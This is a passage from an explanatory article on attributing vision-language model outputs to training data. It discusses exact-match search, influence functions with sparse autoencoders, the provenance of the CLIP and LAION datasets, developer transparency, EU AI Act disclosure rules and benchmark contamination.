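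A match can show that an apparently original sentence came from a story on the web, or that a calculation appeared in the training data. But as Liu and colleagues warn, it does not prove that the document caused the answer. Exact search also fails when a model rewords what it learned. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code snippets. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first far less often than a competing tool did, because every new name interrupted the match.

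Searching text for a VLM's answer covers only part of the training data. The phrase "a red double-decker bus" would probably match a great many captions, but the search would not show which of the accompanying pictures, if any, had affected how the model processed the input photograph.

### Attribution for images and text together

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, combined influence functions with a sparse autoencoder to trace a VLM's answer to training examples, and then to particular words and image regions within them. They used versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 with about 2 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on a task, they placed an autoencoder in one of its later layers, with extra training to make each feature respond to a compact region of the image and to the words that describe it. Because the model's computation passes through the autoencoder,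 the influence of an example can be divided among features:

contribution of feature j at position t = −rₜⱼ · ∂P/∂rₜⱼ

Here rₜⱼ is the feature's activation in the training example, and P is ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) with the approximate curvature in place of H. An inactive feature contributes nothing. For a photograph of cough medicine, the influential training examples included other medicines and containers, and the method divided their influence among features for medicine, bottles and the wooden surface underneath.

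The features it selected did affect the answers. When Yao and colleagues removed the 256 most influential features from the Gemma model, 38% of its answers to questions about everyday pictures changed, compared with 8% when they removed the 256 most active ones. The ranking of training examples is harder to check. When they removed the image and repeated the analysis, the ranking of features stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80, but the correlations for training examples were between −0.56 and −0.80. So the examples that mattered most with the image tended to matter least without it. This is surprising, since unrelated rankings would have correlations near zero. Only retraining without some of the examples could confirm the result, and Yao and colleagues leave such checks to future work.

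Their tests of other approximations also suggest caution. When they tried to use the exact Hessian, running the solver for 160 steps instead of 10 produced an entirely different list of the ten most influential examples. Another approximation gave very stable rankings, but it was almost the same as comparing gradients directly, so it ignored nearly all the information the Hessian was supposed to add. EK-FAC agreed closely with the exact calculation in cases small enough to compute, but this does not guarantee that it predicts the effect of retraining a whole VLM.

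The method also covers only the examples used for fine-tuning. If Gemma had learned in its original training that medicine bottles are usually brown, ranking the fine-tuning examples could not reveal the source. The researchers used a single graphics processor, and models of this size were already near its limit.

### What developers disclose

Radford and colleagues gave only an outline of how OpenAI collected the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. They searched for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The non-profit organisation LAION built LAION-400M to imitate the result, starting from public web data and using CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. Researchers at Meta followed OpenAI's outline more closely in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023). With 400 million pairs, their model classified 70.8% of ImageNet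 photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for a CLIP model of the same design. The reconstruction shows that the method works, but it cannot show which pictures OpenAI used, because different collections can produce equally accurate models.

Public datasets can also disappear. In 2022, LAION released LAION-5B, a larger collection of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew it. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Researchers who use the new version to study a model trained on the original are working with slightly different data from what the model was trained on. Many of the links will stop working over time, so two people who download the dataset in different years will not get the same images.

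The Allen Institute for AI introduced Molmo in 2024 and shares the image descriptions and questions it collected to train it. It asked people to describe pictures aloud, partly to avoid copying the output of closed VLMs. But most versions of Molmo use OpenAI's CLIP as their vision encoder, and some use a Qwen language model. An investigator can therefore search Molmo's own data for red buses, but not everything its components were trained on. Outsiders have a better chance of searching all the training data of Apertus 1.5, because its developers list the datasets.

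Such openness is unusual among leading developers. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 the year before, but the two are hard to compare because the questions and the companies assessed changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose much more than most do.

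The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while those already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to begin enforcing it in August 2026. The Commission's template covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%.

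A summary of this kind would not allow attribution. Knowing that a company collected data from a photography website does not reveal whether it used a particular photograph, and neither influence functions nor exact search can run on a list of domains. The summary could still help an investigator choose what to test. For example, if it named a dataset that overlaps with a benchmark, the investigator would have good reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark.

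In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding training data. Publishing a dataset can also expose personal information, copyrighted works and harmful material, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes such content easier to find. These are stronger arguments against releasing a whole dataset than against letting approved auditors query it. Any developer that holds its own training text could run a tool like OLMoTrace and report only whether a passage appears in it.

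### Uncertain labels and memorised tests

Undisclosed training data affect explanations from inside a model as well as those from outside. The name researchers give a feature depends on the images in their collection, so Yang and colleagues had to add photographs of sea otters to theirs. If a model had learned to recognise one agency's watermark, which appeared mostly on pictures of buses, researchers whose collection had no watermarks might label the feature "bus". A feature that seems dead may respond to something the collection lacks. Searching the original training data would make both mistakes easier to catch.

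Models built to be understood can also depend on undisclosed training data. Chan and colleagues' bird classifier, for example, is a bottleneck model that uses CLIP to score its concepts, so what counts as a "crested head" depends partly on photographs that nobody outside OpenAI can examine. Guide Labs avoided this problem with Steerling-8B by labelling the concepts in its own training text.

Without the training data, it is also hard to rule out contamination, where test questions or images appear in the training set. A heatmap that highlights the right object does not rule it out, since the model may rely on that object to recognise a memorised image. Nor does a model's written reasoning, because it can describe a sensible way to reach an answer that the model had memorised.

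Radford and colleagues could check CLIP for contamination because they had its training images. Across 35 test datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This result is reassuring, but outsiders cannot verify it without access to the training images.

Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model's training data can still alter the test. Vo and colleagues changed well-known optical illusions so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making two circles that are normally equal differ in size. The five models they tested answered only 24% of the altered versions correctly. The models had evidently learned the standard answers, but without the training data nobody can tell whether they learned them from textbook explanations of the illusions or from copies of the test pictures.
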